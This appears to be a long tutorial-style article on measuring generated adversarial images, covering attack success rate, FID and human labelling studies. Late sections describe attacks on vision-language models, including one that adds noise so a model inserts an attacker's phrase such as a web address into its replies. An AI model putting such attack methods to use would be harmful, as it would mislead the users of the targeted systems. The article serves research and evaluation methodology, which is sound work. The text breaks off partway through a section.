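# Measuring the quality of generated adversarial images: attack success rate, FID and human judgement

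## What a generated adversarial image is and what has to be measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and assigns the picture one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 labels, including "green lizard" and "tench", a freshwater fish. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has made or altered so that a classifier gives it the wrong label while people still recognize what it shows. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model.

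Algorithms now generate adversarial images in large numbers, and comparing these algorithms requires measuring the images they produce. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted images that the victim model gets wrong. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a distance between the set of generated images and a set of real photographs. For human judgement, people report what an image shows and whether it looks real. These measures often give conflicting results, largely because the idea of an adversarial image has broadened considerably since researchers first described one.

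### The pixel limit

Early adversarial images were ordinary photographs with a faint pattern added. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such a faint pattern can change a classifier's output. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny shifts can add up to a large change. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. With ε at 0.007, which matched the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, they changed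 the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

The attacker in this setting works under a rule. If x is the original and x′ the altered image, then

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no pixel value may move by more than ε. The expression on the left is the maximum norm, one of several ways to put a number on the size of a change; others count the altered pixels or take the Euclidean length of the change. Researchers commonly set ε at 8/255, eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

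Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explained the limit ε as a way to give evaluators the correct label of every attacked image. Hiring people to label the images is slow and expensive, but if an altered image stays close enough to a photograph with a known label, the evaluator can reuse that label. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without the class changing, whether or not people can see the alteration. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the limit guarantees people will not notice.

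Goodfellow's case for the maximum norm rests on the same reasoning. In a comparison of handwritten digits, the closest 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while random noise that doesn't turn a 4 into another digit moves it by 4.8. A label copied from one image to another because they are close in Euclidean distance could therefore easily be wrong. In the maximum norm, the noise moves the image by 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

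In practice the limit came to stand for both an unchanged label and an unnoticed change, though it fully guarantees neither. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs in five versions, one untouched and four altered with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and asked them to pick out the altered ones. Participants mostly missed the smallest changes, caught those of 4/255 more often than not, and caught those of 8/255 over 80% of the time. They had seen sample alterations beforehand, so a casual viewer would probably do worse. Because four in five pictures were altered, participants might have been inclined to answer "yes", but then they would hardly have missed the 1/255 versions.

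An adversarial change can also alter the correct label by changing what people see in the image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a study in which 40 people judged images with norm-limited changes intended to alter what the picture shows. When people did change their label, the models that best resisted ordinary small perturbations tended to agree with them less often. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a related problem at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Some of the changes that fooled one defended classifier also shifted what people saw in a similar direction, but a benchmark would still have counted them as successful attacks.

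The limit also excludes changes that people would barely notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a photograph is almost invisible but produces a large distance in pixel norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) says that closeness in such a norm may be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two images to look alike.

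### Without the limit

A real attacker often has no reason to keep changes within ε. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will tolerate cropping, a wide border or even a re-filmed television screen, as long as they can follow the fight.

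Adversarial images made without a norm limit are called unrestricted. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that the image remain natural and preserve its meaning. This is much harder to check, because a computer can obtain a norm by subtracting one image from another, but no comparably simple calculation can determine whether an image is natural. Evaluators also can no longer copy the label from a nearly identical image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a contest with human judges, in which attackers could submit any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack counted only if all the judges agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer.

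Many unrestricted attacks edit a photograph, and the simplest edits change its colours. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack, cAdv, which uses a network that adds colour to black-and-white pictures. In one example, cAdv turns a grey road blue and the classifier labels the image "tench", a fish often photographed in blue water, even though a car is clearly visible. This version of the attack could choose any colours, and Bhattad and colleagues conceded that its results do not look realistic. They then changed the attack to favour recolouring things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas, over things like roads.

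Other edits use a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to photographs in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, it can then produce a new picture. To edit an existing photograph, an attacker runs the process in reverse to find a noise-like code for it, adjusts the code slightly towards an image the victim model gets wrong, and turns the code back into a picture. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its attack, ACA, can alter shape, texture and colour together.

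An attacker can also synthesise an image from scratch instead of altering a photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) did this in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, using a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator network learns to tell those pictures from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. ("Adversarial" here refers to the competition between the two networks, not to attacks on classifiers.) Song and colleagues used a GAN that also accepts a class label, and searched its random inputs for pictures of one class that the victim model would put in another. They had in mind an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one instead of putting stickers on it. The new sign's lettering and size may differ from the old one's, but drivers will still see a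 stop sign.

Some measurements are possible only when an adversarial image was made from an original. *AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes a diffusion method that can either edit a photograph or generate an image from scratch. The paper reports ASR and FID for faces generated from scratch. For edited photographs it adds LPIPS and SSIM, which compare an altered image with its original.

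### Two definitions

Song and colleagues start from the set O of legitimate images, meaning pictures that look realistic to people, and an oracle o that gives each of them its true label. The oracle stands for human judgement. With f for the classifier, the unrestricted adversarial images are the set

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The set contains any legitimate image that the classifier and the human oracle label differently. The older, norm-limited adversarial images are a special case. They must also lie within distance ε of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly.

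This definition is broad because it mentions neither an original image nor an attacker, so an ordinary photo that the classifier happens to get wrong counts as adversarial. Goodfellow preferred to define adversarial examples by intent, as inputs designed to cause a mistake, whether or not they succeed. A practical reason for this choice is that if every adversarial image fools the model by definition, the success rate is always 100%. An evaluator who uses Song and colleagues' definition must therefore count attempts separately. Goodfellow also objected to treating human perception as the truth, since people fall for optical illusions too, but accepted that human labels may be the best approximation available in object recognition.

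A stricter definition, meant for edits, comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people. Take an original x from a source 𝒳, for instance ImageNet photographs. Assume that x has exactly one correct label c and that the classifier finds it, f(x) = c. An attack that no pixel norm defines turns x into x′. Write h(x) for the label that human annotators most often give to x, and R_H(x) for a human rating of how modified x appears. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

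1. Label preservation: $h(x') = h(x)$. The label that people give most often is the same before and after.
2. Attack success: $f(x') \neq h(x')$. The classifier gives some other label.
3. Imperceptibility: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$. The average ratings of altered and real images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2 on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

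We assume that the classifier labels x correctly, because otherwise an attacker could claim success without changing the image. We also assume that x has only one correct label, because otherwise the attacker could move the classifier from one correct label to another and count that as an error.

Images made from scratch fall outside this definition because they have no original image x. Fazlija and colleagues say the first and third conditions are the ones that need x. The first does need it as written, but an intended class can replace the original label. For example, if the attacker asked the generator for a 3, people should see a 3. The argument is weaker for the third condition, because their own test compares the average rating of a group of altered images with that of a group of real ones, and a rater may never see both versions of the same picture. An evaluator could run the same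 comparison on synthetic images.

### Four questions

An evaluator can check whether the model misclassifies the image, whether people still give it the correct label, whether it looks real, and whether it stays close to the original. Papers often combine these questions. For example, the ACA paper lists imperceptibility and photorealism as one criterion, and its formal problem statement requires only that the altered image be "natural".

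Fazlija and colleagues distinguish imperceptibility from photorealism by tying imperceptibility to the source of the original images. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting. An altered image that keeps those flaws can pass as one of them even if it is not a good photograph, while a crisp, attractive synthetic image might stand out. Similarity to the original is a separate property, since an image can look entirely real and still differ greatly from the photograph it was made from.

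Which of these properties an attacker needs depends on the attack. The illegal streamer of Gilmer and colleagues needs viewers to recognise the fight and has no need of a convincing copy. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement needs the advertisement to sound innocent, and no listener has an original to compare it with. An evaluator likewise needs a different measure for each property:

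| Question | What the evaluator compares | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model wrong? | The model's label with the correct one | ASR |
| Is the label kept? | People's label with the original or intended class | Human labelling |
| Does the image look real? | Adversarial images with real ones from the same source | Human ratings; FID as an automatic substitute, for whole sets only |
| Does it stay close to its original? | Each altered image with its own original | Full-reference metrics such as LPIPS, SSIM and TOPIQ |

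An adversarial image can fool a model without looking realistic, as an example from the SCOOTER study shows. Natural Color Fool (NCF), one of the attacks in the study, recoloured a photograph from the ImageNet class "green lizard" in a prominent red. The attack succeeded because the victim model gave the result a wrong label, but Fazlija and colleagues single out the colouring as unrealistic. How close the image is to the original depends on how heavily a metric weighs colour against outline.

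It is hard to say whether the image still fits its label. Most people would presumably call the animal a lizard, but if they had to choose from the ImageNet list, where the right answer is "green lizard", some might see that the animal is red and choose another reptile. The raters in the study judged only how modified the images looked, so their ratings cannot show whether the label still fits. The success rate cannot show this either. NCF had the highest success rate of the six attacks, at 92%, but people rated its images the most obviously modified.

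If someone had instead rotated the original photograph by a degree or two, the picture would have looked real and kept its label, but the change measured by a pixel norm would have been large. An image of a lizard generated from scratch could do well on the first three questions, and the fourth would not apply.

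## Counting attack success

An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success, what counts as an attempt and which model is attacked. The recolouring attack cAdv has a rate of 98% in one paper and 31% in another.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever f(x′) ≠ y, where f(x′) is, as before, the label the model gives the altered image x′, and y is the correct label of the original. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports the two rates separately, as U-ASR and T-ASR. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so for a given set of altered images the targeted rate can't be higher than the untargeted rate. The targeted rate also depends on t, since pushing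 a tabby cat into the neighbouring ImageNet class "tiger cat" should be much easier than pushing it into "container ship".

The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model and can compute how each small change to the image would shift its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the image on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes it also fools the victim. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, ran nine attacks on four surrogates and tested the results on eleven classifiers. Images made with cAdv on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fooled ResNet-50 97.6% of the time and the other ten models 40.9% of the time on average. For the diffusion attack ACA, the figures were 88.0% and 60.5%. In these tests, cAdv was therefore the stronger white-box attack and ACA the stronger transfer attack.

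A transfer rate also depends on the surrogate. Pan and colleagues' ACA images fooled ResNet-50 39.6% of the time when the surrogate was Inception-v3 and 62.0% of the time when it was Swin-B. Chen and colleagues compared their 2026 attack, which queries the victim directly, with transfer attacks whose success rates they averaged over all available surrogates. Averaging prevents anyone from picking a surrogate for its favourable results, but a real attacker would pick the best one.

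### The denominator

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 photographs, of which the victim model originally labels 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. The attack makes the model mislabel 600 of the 800, and the 200 stay wrong. The model is now wrong on 800 photographs, so the success rate over all images is 800/1,000, or 80%. Over only the images that the model originally labelled correctly, the rate is 600/800, or 75%. An attacker who returned every photograph unchanged would score 20% over all images and 0% over the correctly labelled ones.

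For N images, the two formulas are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)\neq y_i]$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x'_i)\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

where 𝟙[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the model's accuracy on untouched images is a, and the images it had wrong stay wrong, then

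$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1-a) + a\cdot\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}},$$

which for the example gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. The term (1 − a) is the model's own error rate, and the attacker gets it for free.

Both formulas are in use. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on fooling radar-image classifiers, counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) divides by all N images. *SoK* (2024) argues that the usual success rate rewards attacks on models that already perform poorly, and proposes using the score of unaltered images as the baseline.

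Counting images that a classifier already got wrong can change which classifier looks easier to fool. Pan and colleagues report error rates on untouched photographs that range from 3% for one classifier to 23.5% for another. Images that cAdv made on Inception-v3 fooled the classifier Mixer-B/16 in 20.3% of cases and ViT-B/16 in 18.6%. But Mixer-B/16 already misclassified 17.5% of the untouched photographs, against 6.3% for ViT-B/16. If those stayed wrong, the attack flipped about 3% of the images that Mixer-B/16 had right and about 13% of those that ViT-B/16 had right. On photographs of bird species and car models, the classifiers in the same study averaged error rates of 22% and 25%, respectively, before any attack.

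Dividing by the correctly labelled images removes this bonus, but each victim labels a different set correctly, so two victims are no longer compared on the same images. An evaluator can avoid this by using only images that every victim labels correctly. Liu and colleagues used a test set that nearly met this condition. Their ten networks scored between 76% and 84% on the full ImageNet validation set but at least 99.1% on the 1,000 images chosen for the attacks. With so few initial errors, the two formulas give almost the same success rate.

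Some papers report accuracy under attack instead. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it as the share of all images that the model still labels correctly after the attack, which is 20% in the example. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 12.1% across eleven victim models. Subtracting this from 100% gives 87.9%, which is the rate over all images and so includes those the models misclassified before the attack.

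An image generated from scratch has no original photograph that the classifier could have labelled correctly, so the evaluator has to divide the number of successes by all attempts. The natural baseline is the classifier's error rate on images made by the same generator with the same class labels but no attack.

### The victim model and its preprocessing

Developers can harden a classifier by adversarial training, which means attacking it during training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked images. Fazlija and colleagues chose such a network as the victim in the SCOOTER study, a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They reasoned that an attack would then have to do more than add faint noise. Three of their attacks also appear in Pan and colleagues' tests on a standard ResNet-50:

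| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 97.6% | 30.8% |
| DiffAttack (edits with a diffusion model) | 96.8% | 45.2% |
| ACA | 88.0% | 42.8% |

The two studies used different photographs, so the victim network may not account for the whole gap. Still, no conversion factor would turn one column into the other, because cAdv ranks first on the standard network and last on the hardened one. A 90% success rate on a standard network does not show that an attack is stronger than one with 45% on a hardened network.

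A hardened network isn't harder to fool in every way, either. Natural Color Fool, the attack that turned the green lizard red, achieved its 92% success rate against this network. When Fazlija and colleagues showed the same images to a standard ResNet-50, it classified about two thirds of them correctly. The attack had built the images for the hardened network, so a lower success rate on another network was expected, but training against small pixel changes evidently gave little protection against large colour changes.

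Saving an adversarial image rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels, and software usually resizes or crops the image before it reaches the classifier. Any of these steps can destroy a delicate adversarial pattern. Some defences do this deliberately. DiffPure, for instance, adds noise to an incoming image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. In Pan and colleagues' tests, DiffPure cut the success rate of the pixel-noise attack DI-FGSM on Mixer-B/16 from 100% to 47.6%, while ACA lost far less. Evaluators should therefore report image size, file format and preprocessing alongside the success rate, and test the saved file rather than the values in the attack program's memory.

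### Tries and stopping rules

An attack that can try a thousand times per image has an advantage over one that tries once, and the six attacks in the SCOOTER study differ by this much. SemanticAdv randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. Fazlija and colleagues allowed it 1,000 trials, and its success rate was 14.2%. AdvPP, which samples images from a diffusion model guided partly by the victim model's errors, drew one sample per run and had a success rate of 8.1%.

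Suppose AdvPP could draw ten samples per image and keep any that worked. If every sample had the same 8.1% chance, independently of the others, the rate would rise to

$$1-(1-0.081)^{10} \approx 57\%.$$

The true figure would be lower, because some photographs are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, and extra tries on the nearly impossible ones rarely succeed. But the calculation shows why a success rate means little without the number of tries per photograph.

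Attacks that query the victim have the same problem. *Back in Black* (2021) compares two of them on Inception-v3, for which separate papers reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%. These rates are not comparable on their own, because papers differ in the constraints a success must meet, including whether the attack must finish within a fixed number of queries. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 720 queries per image, while the transfer attacks in their comparison made none. The victim's accuracy was 12.1% under the query attack and 17.7% under the best transfer attack, a gap that partly reflects the harder task the transfer attacks faced.

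The stopping rule also affects the images. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer changes the picture only slightly, but the wrong answer may be so marginal that a little compression reverses it. Continuing the attack makes the error more secure but alters the picture more. In Chen and colleagues' method, each round of queries stops once the intermediate picture fools the victim model, but the diffusion model then keeps removing noise, so only a test of the finished picture can show whether the attack worked.

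A transfer attacker is not supposed to query the victim model, so it needs another signal for when to stop. Liu and colleagues' attack increases the allowed change in steps until a separate validation model's confidence in the true class falls below a threshold. When Fazlija and colleagues ran one version of this attack against their hardened network, only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled it. The rate would presumably have been higher if the attacker had tried each step on the victim and kept whichever worked, but it would no longer have been a transfer rate.

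For tests of a defence, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an image as a success if any of the attacks fools the model on it, instead of reporting a separate average for each attack. Two attacks that each fool a model on half the images may succeed on the same half or on different halves. If the halves are different, an attacker who can use both attacks will succeed on every image.

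### Chance

The photographs are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different rate. For a rate p measured on n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

AdvPP fooled the hardened network on 241 of 2,966 images, or 8.1%. The formula gives a margin of plus or minus 1.0 point, so the interval runs from about 7.1% to 9.1%. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 108 images, with an interval of about 3.0% to 4.3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

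Many papers test on 1,000 images and report differences too small for a set that size to confirm. In Pan and colleagues' tests, their attack fooled the network VGG-19 in 78.8% of cases and the closest competing attack did so in 77.7%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Because both attacks were run on the same photographs, a better comparison counts the images on which only one of them succeeded. The margin of error reflects only the choice of photographs, not how results would vary with a different target network or another run of an attack that uses random numbers.

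### False successes from bad labels

Every formula so far assumes that the label y is correct, but ImageNet labels are often wrong. The original annotators saw an image and one proposed class, and said whether that class was present. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 validation images, the usual source of photographs for attack papers. They had several image models propose labels and kept the original label when all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label.

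Beyer and colleagues ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images had no label left. One image labelled "passenger car" showed a school bus, and one labelled "quill" showed a feather boa. About 29% of the images that people reviewed showed several objects or belonged to a class with a duplicate. Duplicate classes include "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "laptop" and "notebook".

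More recent work found more problems with the labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), trained annotators went through the whole validation set again with suggestions from AI models. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label, against 14.9% in Beyer and colleagues' version. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to how exhaustively their annotators first looked for objects, so it depends partly on how small an object can be and still count.

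These labels can inflate the success rate in several ways. If the label is wrong and the model correctly disagrees with it, the image counts as a success before any attack, at least when the denominator is all images. If the model has learned to repeat the wrong label, an attack that moves it to the right answer counts as a success under either formula. Images with several valid labels, which the SCOOTER definition rules out, are common in some classes. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of "desktop computer" images, so an attack that changes the answer from "desktop computer" to "monitor" usually produces no error.

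Fazlija and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the photographs carefully. Using Beyer and colleagues' labels, they removed every image that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394 images. This nearly emptied the classes "sunglass", "sunglasses", "notebook" and "screen". From each remaining class, they took up to five images that the hardened network labelled correctly with the highest confidence. They inspected these by hand for watermarks, coloured borders, filters and other visible edits, and cropped or replaced images where necessary. They aimed to keep three per class, and the final set has 2,966 images. Although they used only one network to choose the images, four standard classifiers also label about 99% of the set correctly.

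Some images in the set probably still show a second object by the standards of Volkov and colleagues. Success rates on the set are also probably lower than they would be on a random sample, because it consists of the photographs the victim model classified most easily. That seems acceptable for a test of attacks, since nearly every success is due to the attack itself.

The more usual choice is a set of 1,000 photographs from an attack competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, often called the ImageNet-Compatible dataset. Fazlija and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding it. First, some of its images carry watermarks or otherwise look edited, which would confuse people asked to spot alterations. Second, all of them have a standard width and height, which is unrealistic. Third, the victim model should label the original images easily, so that mistakes it would make anyway don't count as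 successful attacks. Pan and colleagues' error rates of 3% to 23.5% on untouched photographs come from this set.

### When the victim answers in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in ordinary text. The evaluator can't check the reply against a fixed list of labels, so they need a rule for deciding which replies count as successful attacks, and usually a second AI model to apply it.

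One common rule measures how similar the reply is to a description of the attacker's target and compares the score with a threshold. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule. In its tests, an existing attack called M-Attack had a targeted success rate of 14.1% and an untargeted rate of 42.6%, averaged over four open models. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the same attack's targeted rate is between 34% and 66%, depending on the victim model. The two papers tested different models, and success rates also depend on the threshold, so the rates alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to the scoring.

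Counting successes also requires a rule for vague replies. *JECA^2* (2026), which attacks models that judge whether a picture is fake, counts an attack as successful only if the model explicitly calls the fake picture real, or says something equivalent, and mentions no sign of tampering. A reply such as "I cannot determine with certainty" therefore counts as a failure. The paper treats its results on commercial models as snapshots, since the companies can change the models at any time, and recommends recording the exact model version, date, prompt and raw reply.

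Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, use a much stricter test. Their attack alters a picture of one object, such as a dog, so that a model reports another, such as a cat. They ask the model separately what the main object is, whether there is a cat and whether there is a dog. Strict success requires the answers "cat", "yes" and "no", all in intelligible language. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol judges the answers. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the target in 80.6% of 469 image pairs, but only 38.2% met the strict test. In many of the other cases, it reported the new object but still reported the old one too.

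Testing with a single question can also overstate the success of an attack fitted to that question. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that adjusts the picture until the model gives a chosen answer to "what is the main object?". This second method did very well on that question but poorly when the model had to describe the scene or deny that the original object was there. Its strict success rate stayed around 24% even when they quadrupled the permitted change to the picture.

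Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, distinguish answers that the attack only disrupted from answers that contain what the attacker wanted. They added noise to photographs to try to make a model include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, when answering an innocent question. They compared 6,615 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the original photograph and one to the noisy version. The answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, but content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in only 50 (0.756%), and the phrase itself in two. Counting every noticeable change as a success would therefore give a success rate about ninety times higher than counting only answers with content related to the phrase.

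Even the 66.4% is a misleading average, because three of the four victim models gave changed answers in at least 99% of pairs and the fourth, BLIP-2, in none. Liu and Lao suggest several possible causes, including that BLIP-2 shrinks the image before processing it, but they did not test which is right.

The paper used the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge and checked it by having Claude Opus 4.7 grade a sample independently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for the attacker's content. The paper describes this as calibration against a "human labeller", but the labeller was another AI model. Two models may well make the same mistakes, so the figure shows that the grading is consistent, but not whether people would agree with it.

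Some attacks fail if they change too much. *ADVEDM* (2025) studies attacks on models that steer cars and robot arms. If an attack scrambles everything the model perceives, the model tends to produce an invalid instruction, and the machine does nothing. An attack that hides one object and leaves the rest of the scene intact is more dangerous, because the model then gives a valid but wrong instruction. The paper therefore reports both ASR and the share of the other content that survives in the model's description. An older attack had a higher ASR than ADVEDM's object-removing attack (85.2% versus 76.8%) but preserved much less of the other content (11.3% versus 66.7%).

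The right criterion depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues want the model's description to omit the original object, while the ADVEDM attack also requires the description to keep the surrounding scene. Success rates under the two criteria can't be ranked against each other, even on the same victim model.

### When the picture has changed class

The most serious weakness of ASR is that it can count a correct classification as a successful attack, even with clean labels, a suitable victim and a sensible denominator. This happens when an attack changes what the picture shows, as even some norm-limited attacks do, so that y, the label of the original photograph, no longer applies. For example, if an attack turns a photograph of a timber wolf into a convincing picture of a Siberian husky and the model classifies it as a Siberian husky, the evaluator records a success even though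 the model is correct.

A diffusion model has more room to do this, because it can redraw the animal, and some methods push it in that direction. At each step, one version of Chen and colleagues' attack finds the wrong class that the victim model scores as most likely and steers the diffusion model towards pictures of that class. This lowered the victims' average accuracy by between 4.1 and 15.3 percentage points, depending on the underlying attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the steering can introduce features of the competing class, and they offer a second version that stays closer to the original description. Accuracy alone cannot show how much of the drop came from fooling the victims and how much from drawing something else.

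Targeted attacks can also succeed by changing the subject of the picture, because the most reliable way to make a model predict "husky" is to generate a picture of a husky. Tuning an attack for ASR alone therefore tends to favour settings that change the subject.

The SCOOTER results may contain such cases. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA's 42.8% success rate on the hardened network amounts to about 1,270 images, and the number of real errors among them depends on what people say the images show.

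## Checking with people that the label is preserved

An evaluator can check whether an adversarial image has kept its label by asking people what it shows. Song and colleagues had to do this because they generated their images from scratch and had no original photograph to copy a label from.

Song and colleagues sent each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each worker saw a page of ten images, with a button beside each image for every possible label. There was also an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. Without it, workers would have had to guess the label of an unreadable image, and some guesses would have matched the intended label by chance. Song and colleagues took the majority vote as the image's true label. As a control, they used the same procedure on ordinary images from MNIST, a standard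 collection of handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

They then attacked two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that pixel changes below a stated size cannot alter the classifier's answer on certain images. The attack produced 1,000 images of each digit for each classifier and kept only images that the classifier got wrong. The usual success rate would therefore be 100%, so Song and colleagues instead reported how many of the images people recognised as the intended digit:

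| Intended digit | Defence by Raghunathan and colleagues | Defence by Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 86.6% | 88.8% |

The overall figure of 88.8% for the Kolter and Wong defence hides a much lower figure for the 1s. People failed to confirm about 1,120 of the 10,000 images, and 427 of those were meant to be 1s. Without the 1s, the overall figure would be 92.3%. The average also depends on how many images of each class the evaluator includes, so two attacks can get different averages just because one produced more 1s. An evaluator should therefore report the confirmed share for each class.

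It isn't clear what went wrong with the 1s. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small addition may turn it into a 7 or make it unrecognisable. The generator may also have drawn poor 1s before any attack. The control doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that workers can read ordinary digits. A second control, using images from the same generator without an attack, would separate errors caused by the generator from those caused by the attack.

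Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) got much higher figures in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Their attack uses StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for broad features, such as the camera angle or the furniture in a bedroom, and for fine random detail. They made 2,400 images by adjusting the broad "style" controls and another 2,400 by adjusting the "noise" controls. Each set had 200 images of each of ten kinds of scene, 200 of cars and 200 of cats. Three workers labelled each image, and the majority confirmed the label of 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. Style changes can recolour a scene or add and remove objects, and Poursaeed and colleagues say that a few of the results were unrecognisable.

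These figures don't show that the StyleGAN attack is better at preserving labels in general. The attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, usually after 2 to 10 small steps, and people rarely confuse a car with a cat. The same paper attacks a classifier that sorts faces into male and female, and some of those edits removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. These edits change features that people would use to choose a label, but the labelling study included no faces.

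### Wording the question

The workers in both studies chose from a list of labels and never saw an original image. Free labelling of this kind gives them no hint of the intended answer, but an evaluator can end up blaming the attack for mistakes it didn't cause. If a photograph was already blurry, or belongs to a class that few people have heard of, workers will mislabel the altered version whether or not the attack changed anything. An evaluator can correct for this by having people label the originals too, as the SCOOTER definition requires. Free labelling is also awkward when the list is long, since nobody can choose sensibly among 1,000 ImageNet labels.

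The alternative is a paired question, in which people see the original beside the altered image and say whether the meaning has changed. They can answer without knowing the name of the class. Someone who has never heard of a tench can still see whether two pictures show the same kind of fish.

But showing people the original image also tells them what to look for. They may recognize a lizard in a green smear that they could not have named on its own, which makes the attack look better at preserving labels than it is. The comparison can also make the attack look worse, because it draws attention to every difference and "meaning" is vague. People could easily disagree about whether the lizard that Natural Color Fool turned red still has the same meaning.

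Asking people whether a proposed label fits a single image is also leading. ImageNet's original annotators answered this kind of question, which may explain some of the dataset's wrong labels. Free labelling seems better for a short list of familiar classes. The paired question is more useful when people can see a difference they can't name, but it can't be used for images made from scratch, because they have no original to be paired with.

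### How far a majority vote helps

Suppose each of five workers has an 80% chance of labelling an image correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

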